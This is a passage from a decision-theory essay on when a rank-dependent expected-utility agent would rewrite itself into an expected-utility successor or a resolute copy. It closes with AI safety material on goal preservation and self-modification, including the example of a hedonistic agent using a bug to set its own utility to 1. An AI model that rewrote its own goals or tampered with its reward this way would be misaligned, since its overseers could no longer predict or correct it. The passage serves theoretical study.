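| 0.45 | Take the million | Below 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | Take the million | Below 1.1 | 1 |

An agent with probability 0.44 and an agent with probability 0.45 have the same attitudes and almost the same beliefs, but they need successors that make opposite choices. Neither would lose much by adopting the other's successor, since the two plans have nearly the same value at these probabilities, but the difference between the successors remains after the rewrite.

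An agent whose expectations change doesn't always need to choose a different utility function. Pettigrew's agent with r(p) = p³, for example, may be offered bets on a tennis match. If it knows that the two bets will be on opposite players, it wants a successor that accepts both for a sure gain of 1, and its own utility function will do. If the second bet is equally likely to be on the same player or the other one, it wants a successor that declines everything. A successor that values gains as the agent does will decline everything if it counts losses more than four times as heavily. But that successor would still accept both bets if it knew they were on opposite players, because it couldn't lose. So the same function works for either expectation, which is impossible for the two Allais trees.

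### When the agent rewrites itself

Suppose the agent in Pettigrew's two problems waits to rewrite itself until it learns that it faces the second one. It now compares only a′ and b′, and wants a successor that picks a′. This requires φ(4) + φ(19) to exceed φ(7) + φ(9), which reverses one of the earlier conditions, so no function can meet both. The agent's desires haven't changed, and it has learned only which of the two expected problems it faces.

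Waiting this long also removes the reason to rewrite, because an agent certain to face one problem already makes the choice it ranks best. Only an agent that rewrites itself before it hears the news can gain the 0.25 from switching to (b, b′).

News can also arrive gradually. *Self-recommending decision theories* considers only even odds between the two problems, but the REU formula gives the value of each plan at any odds. The best plan depends on the probability of the second problem as follows.

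| Probability of the second problem | Best plan | A utility function that carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | (a, b′) | −1/x |
| Between 1/3 and about 0.854 | (b, b′) | min(x, 9) |
| Above about 0.854 | (a, a′) | Logarithm of x |

A tip that raised this probability from 50% to 90% would change the target utility function. If one copy of the agent rewrote itself just before the tip and another just after, their preferences would differ permanently. Hearing the tip later wouldn't lead the first copy to adopt the second's utility function, because an expected-utility agent doesn't want to revise its utility function in response to news.

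In the tree for A and B, the draw has the same effect. If the agent rewrites itself before the draw, five million must be worth less than 1.1 times as much as one million. If it rewrites itself only after reaching the choice, the ratio must be above 1.1, and the formula again gives 2, as in u.

### What else the agent stands to gain or lose

So far, the agent's outcomes have depended only on the choices under study. An agent that also faced other risks would rank the same bets differently, even if those risks were independent of the bets.

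When r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble is the average utility of the lower of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws exceed x is the square of the chance that one does. If utility is linear in money, an even bet that wins or loses 1 has an REU of −0.5, since the lower of two draws is −1 three times out of four and +1 otherwise.

Now suppose the agent's background wealth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the bet. The bet can change which of the two draws of total wealth is lower only if the background amounts are within 2 of each other, which happens about 4% of the time. Otherwise, the bet is equally likely to add 1 to the lower draw or subtract 1 from it, and these effects cancel. The bet therefore lowers the agent's valuation by only about 0.01, from 33.33 to 33.32.

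The next table repeats the calculation for narrower ranges of background wealth. The agent would accept an even chance of losing 1 or winning more than the amount in the last column. The figures come from applying the REU formula to these bets, which neither Thoma and Weisberg nor Buchak considers.

| Width of the background range | Effect of an even bet of ±1 on value | Win needed to offset a loss of 1 |
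|---|---|---|
| 0 (no background risk) | −0.50 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 2.33 |
| 10 | −0.09 | 1.23 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1.02 |

Two agents can have the same u and the same r, and expect the same offer of an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1, yet want different successors. An agent with no background risk wants a successor that declines the offer, while an agent whose background wealth ranges over 100 wants one that accepts it.

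The agent's own utility function u would work for the second agent, but the formula doesn't return u. When background wealth ranges from 0 to 100 and the best plan is to decline any bets, the formula gives φ(x) = 2x − x²/100. The slope of this function falls from 2 at the bottom of the range to 0 at the top. Between 49 and 51 it only falls from 1.02 to 0.98, so the successor is almost risk-neutral about small bets. Background risk makes the agent's caution hard to see in these bets but doesn't remove it. The successor would still exchange an even chance of 0 or 100 for any certain amount above about 29.

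Background risk can be correlated with the bet. In a case from the philosopher James Joyce that Buchak discusses, Jacob has r(p) = p² and values money linearly. He would pay 9 cents for a bet that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. If he owned nothing else, he would want at least 51 cents to sell such a bet. But if he already owned the bet, he would sell an identical one for as little as 9 cents, because the two would cancel out. So an agent's ranking of its successors depends on what it holds at the time, as well as on how uncertain its future is.

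### Is the sure million really sure?

Thoma and Weisberg's dispute with Buchak over the Allais choices is also about background risk. When Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, A's value falls by about 0.113 and B's by only about 0.090, which puts B ahead. For an agent that sees its prospects this way, the best plan in the tree for A and B is to gamble.

The successor must then gamble too, which reverses the earlier requirement. If we apply the formula to the bell curves and average φ over the lives that might follow each prize, five million is worth about 1.21 times as much as one million, measured from the average for winning nothing. The ratio was 1 when we treated prizes as final.

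Thoma and Weisberg looked for other risk functions that would restore the Allais pattern. When the curves have a standard deviation of 0.2, they found that no exponent between 1 and 10 works. As the exponent rises, the agent starts to prefer the 11% chance of one million to the 10% chance of five million before it prefers the sure million to B. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 work, but the range shrinks as the curves widen, and at 0.19 it lies entirely between 2.5 and 2.6. They doubt that such a narrow range could explain a common attitude. They also consider a standard deviation of 0.1 implausibly small, because it implies near certainty that life with the million will turn out better than one would have expected without it.

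They also assume that winning more money reduces uncertainty, with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for winning nothing, one million and five million. The agent with r(p) = p² still prefers B, though only by 0.945 to 0.944.

Buchak first replies that these curves have the wrong shape. A million makes a wider range of good lives possible, and it provides security by making the worst lives much less likely. The curve for the million should therefore have a long tail on the left, and the curve for winning nothing should have one on the right. She also thinks five million is worth less than twice as much as one million to most people. If it is worth 1.3 times as much, the lopsided curves restore the Allais pattern for r(p) = p² with spreads of up to 0.17. She concedes that all these assumptions are speculative, since nobody knows how most people who make the Allais choices view the sums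 involved.

Her second reply is that people who are asked about the Allais choices treat the million as a final outcome and ignore the rest of life, just as people who are asked about a runaway trolley ignore the chance that someone will notice it in time. REU explains why people who treat the million this way choose A.

The second reply defends REU well as an account of how people reason in a thought experiment. It is less useful to an agent about to rewrite itself, because the successor will have to deal with whatever comes after the prize. A gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value under REU, so if a million is only a means to an uncertain life, the agent has to include that uncertainty when it calculates F. If the outcome is final, the ratio is still 1.

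An agent could also be mistaken about how much background risk it faces. If that risk has a standard deviation of 0.1 and five million is worth twice as much as one million, an agent with an exponent of 2 wants its successor to gamble, while an agent with an exponent of 2.05 wants it to take the million. When the choice is this close, an agent that makes a small error in describing the future can create the wrong successor.

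### What counts as an outcome

All these targets assign utilities to final outcomes, regardless of how the successor reached them. If utility can also depend on how an outcome was reached, almost any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function. In Pettigrew's two problems, for example, we could assign a utility of 1 to any payoff reached through a or a′ and 0 to any payoff reached through b or b′. The unmodified agent would then already count as an EU agent. We could also find such a utility function for a resolute copy, or for a successor that chose whichever option came first alphabetically.

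In 2015 Pettigrew proposed a more disciplined way of redescribing an REU agent as an EU agent. Buchak explains and rejects this proposal in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. She had argued earlier that if utilities can depend on every detail of how an outcome came about, without further constraints, we can attribute almost any utilities and any probabilities to the agent, but that constraining utilities enough to prevent this makes it impossible to assign them consistently.

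Pettigrew's proposal treats an outcome as a pair, consisting of what the agent gets and the gamble that produced it. It then assigns each pair a new utility in three steps:

1. Group together all the outcomes of the gamble that have the same utility u.
2. Work out how much each group contributes to the gamble's REU.
3. Divide that contribution by the group's probability.

The expected value of the new utilities (Buchak's u*) then equals the gamble's REU. Grouping equally good outcomes makes the method consistent. An earlier version that Buchak had considered treated these outcomes separately, so their new utilities depended on which was listed first. She accepts that Pettigrew has solved this problem.

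Buchak illustrates her remaining objection with a gamble that yields utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With r(p) = p², its REU is 4.14. The second column of the table gives the new utilities, and the next two give what they would be if we first lowered u by 3 or by 5. The last column, which isn't part of her example, gives φ, assuming that this gamble is the best plan and setting φ(3) to 0.

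| Original utility u | u* | u* if u is lowered by 3 | u* if u is lowered by 5 | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1 | 0 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The best outcome gets the lowest value in the second column. Buchak doesn't think this is necessarily fatal, because u* assigns values to outcomes as parts of a particular gamble, and the agent might rank these differently from outcomes it could have for certain. She is more concerned that the order changes from one column to the next. Lowering every utility by the same amount doesn't change the agent's preferences, so if there is a fact about how the agent ranks the redescribed outcomes, u* doesn't capture it. She calls u* "a muddle" of two attitudes, how much the agent values an outcome and how much weight it gives to worse and better cases.

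Someone who regards utilities purely as a way of summarizing choices can accept the changes in order, since the expected value of u* still ranks gambles correctly. Buchak replies that even on this view, u* doesn't correspond to any recognizable feature of the agent's preferences.

φ avoids the objection because it multiplies the gains from one outcome to the next, and those gains stay the same when we lower u. It also assigns each outcome a single utility that applies to every option the successor might face, whereas u* needs a new set of utilities for every gamble.

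A simpler objection, for an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself, is that redescribing the agent doesn't change what it does. In the tree for A and B, it would still gamble, and would still pay a fee beforehand to prevent itself from gambling. The question of which utility function it would adopt has a substantive answer only if we first fix what counts as an outcome, without looking at the agent's choices.

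### What stays fixed

Once we fix the outcomes, the agent's expectations, its background risks and the time of the rewrite, we can calculate the value of every plan. If one plan is better than all the others, every target utility function leads to the same choice in every problem the agent thinks it may face, because a function that led the successor to choose differently would not carry out that plan. For example, the φ given by the formula, the function min(x, 9), and even the function that values only payoffs of 7 and 8 all lead to b in the first of Pettigrew's problems and b′ in the second.

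If several plans tie for best, the agent's preferences do not determine the successor's choices. In the Allais trees, this happens when q is exactly 0.79/1.78 (about 0.444). One acceptable successor then takes the million and another gambles. The agent is indifferent between them because V(F) is the same for both.

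## When a resolute copy does better than any expected-utility successor

Since a resolute copy carries out the plan with the highest V(F), an EU successor can at best tie with it. They tie whenever r is convex and the agent has foreseen every problem it might face, because the formula for φ then gives an EU successor that carries out a best plan. The proof doesn't cover risk-seeking agents, whose r is concave, and for some of them the resolute copy does strictly better.

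The difference lies in how the agent values a mixture of two plans, in which a random draw determines the plan it follows. Under a mixture, the chance of getting at least a given outcome is an average of the chances under the two plans. If r is convex, r of an average is never higher than the average of the r's, so a mixture is never worth more than the better of the two plans. If r is concave, the inequality is reversed, and a mixture can be worth more than either plan. For an EU agent, a mixture is worth the average of its parts, so the agent may be willing to mix but never has a reason to.

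With finitely many plans, a resolute copy can beat every EU successor only if the agent sometimes values a mixture of plans above every plan in it. Suppose the agent never does. If no mixture of other plans has the same distribution as the best plan, some utility function makes that plan the only best choice for an EU agent, though the function may not be increasing. If some mixture does have the same distribution, one of the plans in it must be just as good as the best plan. We can repeat the argument with that plan until we reach one that an EU successor would carry out, so that successor ties with the resolute copy.

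### A risk-seeking agent

An agent with r(p) = √p and u linear in money has to choose between 1 for sure and a fair coin toss that pays √2 (about 1.414) or nothing. Since r(1/2) is about 0.707, the toss has an REU of 0.707 × 1.414 = 1, and the agent is indifferent.

Suppose it expects to face this choice on either Monday or Tuesday, with equal probability, and will know which day it is.

| Plan | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of 1.414 | V |
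|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 1 on both days | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble on both days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gamble on one day only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.073 |

Mixing helps because √p rises steeply near zero. A 1/4 chance of the larger prize gets a weight of 1/2, and doubling the chance to 1/2 raises the weight only to 0.707. This example isn't from the literature, and its figures come from applying the REU formula directly.

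An EU successor faces the same two options on both days. It takes the sure 1 on both days if φ(1) is above the average of φ(0) and φ(√2), and gambles on both if φ(1) is below that average. Only a successor that is exactly indifferent can gamble on one day and not the other, depending on how it breaks ties. If it always breaks ties in favor of the safer option, it scores 1. If it breaks them by tossing a coin, it happens to produce the best distribution. The unmodified agent is also indifferent on both days, so its score also depends on how it breaks ties. The resolute copy remembers which day is for gambling and scores 1.073.

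A small change to the example rules out a lucky tie-break. Suppose Monday has probability 0.3 and Tuesday 0.7, and the gamble wins 1.414 with probability 49% on Monday and 51% on Tuesday. The EU successors in the table assign utility 0 to winning nothing and 1 to the sure 1.

| Plan | V | Successors that carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on Monday only | 1.079 | Resolute copy |
| Gamble on Tuesday only | 1.058 | Unmodified agent; EU successor that values 1.414 at 2 |
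| Gamble on both days | 1.004 | EU successor that values 1.414 at 2.1 |
| Never gamble | 1 | EU successor with u |

The agent wants to gamble on Monday, the day with the worse odds, because Monday is less likely. If the gamble were a fair coin flip, the agent would ideally take it about 29% of the time, which is worth 1.082, and Monday's probability is much closer to 29% than Tuesday's. An EU successor that gambled with a 49% chance of winning but refused with a 51% chance would have to like winning nothing at least as much as winning 1.414. Every EU successor that prefers winning 1.414 to winning nothing falls short of the resolute copy by at least 0.021, however it breaks ties.

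A resolute copy doesn't always do better than every EU successor when r is concave. If the fair coin paid 2.5 instead of 1.414, the best plan would be to gamble on both days, and an EU successor with u would do so. The proof for convex r also doesn't cover an S-shaped r, which is concave over part of its range, so an agent with one would have to compare its plans case by case.

### The parent's coin

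Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a parent with one treat and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the treat but prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either one. No expected-utility agent can have this preference, because it values any mixture of two equally good outcomes the same as either outcome. Once the coin has landed, the parent is again choosing between giving the treat to a particular child and tossing a coin, and so seems to have the same reason to toss again.

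The agent with r(p) = √p has the same difficulty if it can toss a coin when it reaches its choice. Tossing to decide between the sure 1 and the gamble is worth 1.073, while either option alone is worth 1. After the coin lands, either option is still worth 1 and another toss is worth 1.073. A naive agent will therefore keep paying to toss if each toss costs less than 0.073, while a resolute copy tosses once and accepts the result.

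But REU can't explain the parent's preference. It depends only on how good the possible outcomes are and how likely they are, so it assigns a coin toss between two equally good outcomes the same value as either outcome. The parent must value plans in some other way, such as by multiplying the two children's chances. That gives 1/4 for a fair coin and 0 for giving the treat to one child outright.

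In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson propose that a chance of getting something can be valuable in itself, and that a 1/2 chance of getting it is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. This explains why someone would want to spread the chances between two people. It also explains why the decision maker wouldn't toss again after the coin favours one of them. A second toss would give the other person an overall chance of 3/4 and the original winner only 1/4, destroying the equality that made the first toss attractive.

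In a harder case, the decision maker can give a good to one person outright, or toss a coin between two others, with a small loss to whoever wins. The coin looks better before the toss because it spreads the chances, but afterwards giving the good to the first person looks better because it avoids the loss. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a fair-minded decision maker will still honour the result, because the toss gave two people a real chance, which benefited them whichever way the coin fell, and ignoring the result would take that benefit away. The decision maker can foresee having this reason after the toss. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this wise choice, a combination of resolve and sophistication.

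They don't defend every resolute agent in this way. Some people would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn when they know the odds than when they don't, and later news about the urn can change which bet has known odds. They argue that an agent that stuck to its original plan after such news would ignore a change in its evidence and gain no lasting benefit.

By this standard, the REU agent has a weak case. If it planned to take the sure 1 on Tuesday, gambling when Tuesday arrives would not spoil anyone's chance. Its only reason for keeping to the plan is that the plan was better as a whole, so it needs a more general defence of resolute choice.

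A desire for fairness can violate independence even when no coin is flipped. Alice and Bob are a couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They will move there if he gets the job. Because Bob already has a good chance of getting his favorite outcome, they agree to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job. They therefore prefer Boston to Atlanta on its own, but Atlanta to Boston as a fallback, which independence forbids.

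To put numbers on this, suppose they rank plans by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's, and that the places have these utilities:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 9 |

On its own, Boston scores 2 × 3 = 6 and Atlanta scores 4 × 1 = 4. But with an 80% chance of California, Atlanta is the better fallback, scoring 2.4 × 7.4 = 17.76 compared with 2 × 7.8 = 15.6 for Boston. If the job falls through and someone offers to switch them to Boston for a penny, they will refuse as long as they keep to their agreement.

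An EU successor could carry out this agreement just as well, using any utility function that ranks California first, Atlanta second and Boston third. It falls short only when the couple wants to randomize between cities. If Alice valued Atlanta at 3 and Boston at 1, and Bob did the reverse, each city would score 3 × 1 = 3 and a coin toss between them would score 2 × 2 = 4. The couple would then need a successor that chose one city on heads and the other on tails. An EU agent that assigns utilities to the cities will do this only if it is indifferent between them.

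### Aiming for a band

Armstrong describes agents that are even further from expected utility in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). In his example, the agent counts a plan as a complete success if it puts the expected value of some quantity U between 4 and 6, and as a complete failure otherwise. The agent has three actions, which set U to 0, 5 and 10. One of them, picked uniformly at random, becomes unavailable, and the agent chooses between the other two.

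A deterministic plan has to say what the agent will choose from each of the three possible pairs, so there are eight plans:

| Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 0 and 10 | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |

Only the top two plans succeed, and both are circular. The first is to pick 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. An EU agent never has circular preferences, so it can't be relied on to follow either plan. Choosing at random from every pair would also give an expected U of 5, but an EU agent would do that only if it were indifferent between all three actions, and then it would be equally willing to follow any of the six plans that fail.

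In this example, the agent doesn't need to rewrite itself. It can wait to see which action chance removes, take 5 if it is available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. Armstrong points out that this depends on the values of U. If the actions set U to 0, 4 and 11, the same two plans succeed and the same six fail, but an agent that waits may have to choose between 0 and 4. It then cannot raise expected U above 4, so it has a reason to change itself in advance.

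He thinks the design has some intuitive appeal for AI systems because it rules out plans that push U to an extreme, which might have dangerous side effects. But it still allows an agent to mix an extreme plan with a deliberately ineffective one, so he doesn't regard it as safe.

Satisficers look similar to band-seekers but can become EU agents. In Armstrong's sense, a satisficer wants expected U to reach some threshold and doesn't care how far above it goes. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* observes that an agent that maximizes expected U always does at least as well on this measure as one that doesn't, so if any successor reaches the threshold, the maximizer does too. A band-seeker has no such guarantee, because a maximizer may overshoot the band.

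A commenter on that post gives an example in which the satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down, she gets 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10, which raises her expected total to the target of 9. Another commenter notes that she could get the same result without becoming a maximizer, by choosing a complete strategy at the start and keeping to it. She could still choose among strategies that meet the target the way she did before.

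The post's title is a little too strong, because a satisficer that would reach its threshold anyway has no reason to change. Armstrong's 2017 post more carefully describes maximizing as compatible with satisficing. This kind of satisficer is also easy to confuse with an EU agent that has utility min(x, 9), which is already a maximizer. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of 10, so it satisfies Sally, but it is almost worthless to an agent whose utility stops rising at 9.

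### Is it rational to keep to the plan?

If a resolute copy is sometimes the best successor, it matters whether resolute choice is defensible. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Hammond's argument that only an EU agent can have both dynamic consistency (carrying out the plan it made) and consequentialism (choosing only by what can still happen). An unmodified REU agent gives up dynamic consistency, while a resolute copy keeps it by giving up consequentialism.

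Dynamic consistency is the assumption that protects an agent from exploitation. Suppose an agent compares complete plans, always prefers a plan that does better in every case, and then does what it planned. Whether or not it obeys independence, it can't end up with a plan that does worse in every case than another it had available. The post originally claimed that sophisticated agents are protected too, but its author withdrew this after a commenter pointed out that they may have to settle for such a plan.

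The case for consequentialism is that an agent can no longer affect branches that didn't happen. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* argues that an agent that lets those branches influence its choice satisfies its own preferences less well than it could in its actual circumstances. On this view, it is strange to worry that money pumps leave an agent worse off than necessary while recommending choices that do the same.

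Machina replies that consequentialism is just independence applied over time. Independence lets an agent ignore whatever two gambles have in common, and consequentialism lets it ignore whatever has already failed to happen, so an agent that rejects independence has no reason to accept consequentialism. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes this reply and finds it compelling. The reply shows that Hammond's argument can't persuade someone who has already rejected independence for considered reasons. But it doesn't show that consequentialism is false, and someone who finds consequentialism plausible in its own right can take Hammond's argument as a reason to accept independence.

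According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, Gustafsson poses a dilemma for the resolute agent. If the agent still prefers to deviate from its plan when it chooses, then sticking to the plan goes against its own preferences, which seems an irrational way to get what it wants. If it no longer prefers to deviate, its preferences have changed, and the success of the new preferences doesn't justify the old ones.

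The agent can accept the second alternative if it is only deciding what to become. It only needs to show that it ranks the successor highest, which it does, not that its original preferences were rational. The dilemma is more serious for someone defending REU as a theory of rational choice.

Machina and McClennen respond to the first alternative differently. McClennen's resolute agent settles on a plan and doesn't reconsider it later. Machina's agent does have preferences at the later choice, but they take into account the risks it has already run. In the tree for A and B, it would prefer the million at that choice because it would still count the 89% chance of a million it had before the draw. It therefore doesn't act against its preferences, though they depend on events that a consequentialist considers irrelevant.

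The LessWrong post gives an answer closer to Machina's. It favours ergodicity economics, which judges strategies by the long-run growth of one person's wealth. Its author says that an agent that cares about its whole path through time has the same preference at every point and never needs to override it. A commenter objects that an EU agent whose utility is the logarithm of final wealth would make the same choices in the cases described, and such an agent satisfies independence. The author replies that the two theories lead to different choices when gains add up instead of compounding. Either way, an agent that never wants to deviate from its plan isn't a test of resolute choice.

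In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma argues that doing badly over a series of choices can't show that preferences like the REU agent's are irrational. She thinks this holds whether the agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what it ultimately wants or prospects matter to it only because of the outcomes they may lead to. In the second case, it is hard to see what of ultimate value the agent would lose by overriding its later ranking of two prospects.

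Buchak's theory doesn't settle the question. REU ranks gambles, and most of her formal examples involve a single choice, so philosophers disagree about what the theory requires of an agent that chooses repeatedly. Her point that a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value helps the resolute agent, because it makes the plan and the later choice different things to evaluate, and ranking them differently isn't contradictory. But it gives no reason to think that the earlier evaluation should prevail.

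### Resolve that is part of the code

Because of weakness of will, a person may sincerely resolve to take the million and still gamble when the moment comes. Ulysses guarded against this kind of weakness by having himself tied to the mast instead of relying on willpower. For an agent that can rewrite itself, resolving to follow a plan and binding itself to the plan are the same act. If the rewrite works as intended, the copy will follow the plan, so the agent can count on the plan's full value.

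A resolute copy, though, keeps the old u and r, and in the tree for A and B they still favour the gamble when the copy reaches the choice. If the copy can rewrite itself again and uses its old rule to decide whether to, it will delete its resolve just before it has to act on it. The agent can prevent this by making the plan cover later rewrites as well as ordinary choices. An EU successor needs no such safeguard because it never prefers to rewrite itself, which is a reason to choose it when the two options tie. Otherwise, the agent has to weigh the need for the safeguard against the gap between them, which was 0.021 in the example with two days.

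A comment on *On The Independence Axiom* makes a related point with Derek Parfit's example of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue the hitchhiker only if he expects to be paid when they reach town. An agent that considers only what is still possible won't pay once it is in town, so if it can, it will rewrite itself beforehand as an agent that keeps its commitments. The commenter concludes that consequentialism isn't stable. The hitchhiker example depends on a driver who can predict what the agent will do, but an REU agent can have a reason to abandon consequentialism even if nobody is predicting its choices.

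Writing the plan into the code also means that the copy can't be criticized for acting against its present preference. It can't deviate from the plan, and nobody calls Ulysses irrational for staying on the ship while the ropes hold him there. The only choice left to assess is the original agent's decision to create the copy, and that decision has the highest V available. The drawback is that u and r no longer explain what the copy does in any problem the plan covers, because there it follows instructions. They determined the plan, and they may guide the copy again in a problem the plan leaves out.

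### Updateless agents and independence

A resolute copy closely resembles what contributors to LessWrong call an updateless agent. Such an agent chooses a policy that specifies what to do after every possible observation, and judges that policy by the probabilities the agent had before observing anything. When it learns that a coin has landed heads, it still cares about what its policy would have achieved on tails.

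*On The Independence Axiom* draws on a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". As far as he knew, every argument for utility functions assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it learns that it isn't in them. The post equates this assumption with independence, since both require the agent to evaluate each branch separately. It concludes that the most stable agents may be ones that violate independence.

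A commenter objected that an updateless agent may appear to violate independence in individual choices but can still obey it when choosing a policy. The agent then has an ordinary utility function, which it applies to policies instead of individual actions. The post's author accepted that this was possible and said the argument was mainly against applying independence to individual choices, as economists and financial advisers do. The author left open whether one can always restore independence by moving to a higher level, and whether doing so is useful.

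Another commenter, Wei Dai, recalled that updateless decision theory grew partly out of his doubts about independence in 2009. His original version still maximized expected utility, which he described as a placeholder until someone found a better way to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether the agent chooses a policy in advance or chooses afresh after each observation. The other is how it ranks the resulting distributions over outcomes. Any combination is possible:

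| | Ranks distributions by expected utility | Ranks distributions by REU |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses afresh after each observation | Ordinary EU agent | Unmodified agent |
| Chooses a policy in advance | Updateless EU agent | Resolute copy |

The two agents in the expected-utility column make the same choices, apart from ties, unless someone in the problem responds to their policies, as in Newcomb's problem or the hitchhiker problem. This is because, as shown earlier, an EU agent can find the best plan by choosing the best option in each problem separately. The commenter is therefore right that an updateless agent can obey independence. But the resolute copy is also updateless, and it violates independence even when it compares whole policies. Garrabrant has similarly suggested that an updateless agent could start with any complete ranking of lotteries and pick the policy that leads to the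 lottery it ranks highest.

Choosing a policy in advance weakens Hammond's argument for independence, which requires an agent's choices at different times to be consistent. An agent that makes a single choice of policy has no later choice that could conflict with it. Someone who thinks the agent should still obey independence needs an argument that applies to that single choice.

*On The Independence Axiom* discusses an argument for the axiom that Benja Fallenstein gave in 2012. She imagined a perfect reasoner choosing among complete plans, each covering every situation. If one result of an experiment would make a plan look better than it does now, and the other would make it look no worse, she argued that the reasoner should already think better of the plan. Her reasoning resembles the rule that a person can't expect to become more confident whatever the evidence turns out to be.

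The agent with r(p) = √p violates the mirror image of this principle. In the example with two equally likely days, it values the plan to gamble only on Monday at 1.073. It also knows that once it learns which day it is, it will value the rest of the plan at 1, whether it is Monday or Tuesday. It therefore expects its valuation to fall whatever it learns.

The post answers Fallenstein that real agents live through time and can't survey all possible histories from outside. This doesn't address the resolute copy, which follows a plan that the original agent chose by surveying the histories from outside. A better reply is that the extra 0.073 comes from having both days in the plan, so it disappears once the agent knows which day it is. The original dispute about independence is over whether that kind of value can be a reason to prefer a plan.

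## Whether the rewrite preserves the agent's goals

AI safety researchers often claim that a capable agent will try to keep whatever goals it has. Omohundro (2008) gave the standard argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions also pursue it, so the agent has a reason not to change that goal. Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that advanced systems will have unless their designers counteract it.

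Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and he expects almost all of them to then protect those functions from modification. An REU agent starts with preferences that no utility function reproduces. If it gives its successor a target utility function φ, the successor has a reason to defend φ, so it matters whether φ captures the goals the agent started with.

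### The goal-preservation theorem

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* proves a formal version of the argument. In its model, at each time step an agent acts in the world and chooses the policy it will follow at the next step. It can keep its current policy or switch to another, such as a different computer program. In a variant, it chooses its next utility function instead, then follows a policy that is best according to that function. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these up, giving less weight to later steps.

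Whether such an agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Utility function it applies to later steps | Policy it expects to make later choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present one | Gives itself a utility function that is always 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Doesn't care how it modifies itself, so may damage itself |
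| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Makes only modifications that lose nothing by its present utility function |

One example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, but a realistic agent doesn't, because it currently values winning at chess and its future self would no longer try to win.

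The theorem covers the realistic agent. Let h be the history so far, and let Q₁(h, a) be the expected total utility of taking action a after h, according to the initial utility function and given the policy the agent will then have. If the initial policy π₁ is optimal, and πₜ is whatever policy the agent has given itself by step t, then

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

The agent may rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but it never makes a choice that is worse by its original standard. This holds whatever the agent observes, but only for histories that its own actions lead to. A modified policy could still choose badly after an action the agent would never take.

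The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that modifications affect the world only through the agent's later actions. The agent must also give every possible observation some probability. Most importantly for an REU agent, the theorem assumes that the agent values the future by its expected utility.

### The step that fails

The proof uses expected utility at one point, where it calculates the value of adopting a successor as an average over observations. The agent's present policy is already optimal, so no successor can do better after any observation. If a successor would choose worse after some observation, the value of adopting it must be lower than the value of staying the same, and the agent rejects it.

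This reasoning fails in the tree for A and B. The agent will observe either that the draw has given it a million or that it has a choice to make. By the old rule, a successor that would take the million at the choice does as well as the unmodified agent after the first observation and worse after the second. Yet before the draw, the agent ranks this successor above itself. This is possible because the REU of a plan isn't an average of the REUs of its parts, so it can rise when one of them falls and the rest stay the same.

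An EU agent that judges the future by its present preferences will want to keep its present rule, or one that chooses just as well. An REU agent that judges the future this way may want to replace its rule. It is still realistic in the sense of the theorem, since it correctly predicts what each successor would do and applies its present ranking to the results. Unlike the hedonistic agent, it doesn't adopt φ in order to enjoy high scores on φ.

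Other exceptions to goal preservation are better known. A commenter under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* cites a list from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* of situations in which an agent serves its goals by changing them. It might do so because other agents might read its goals and respond to them, because it has preferences about what its own goals should be, or because its goals take up too much storage or processing. None of these applies to the REU agent, which would change even if it were alone, cared only about outcomes and had unlimited memory.

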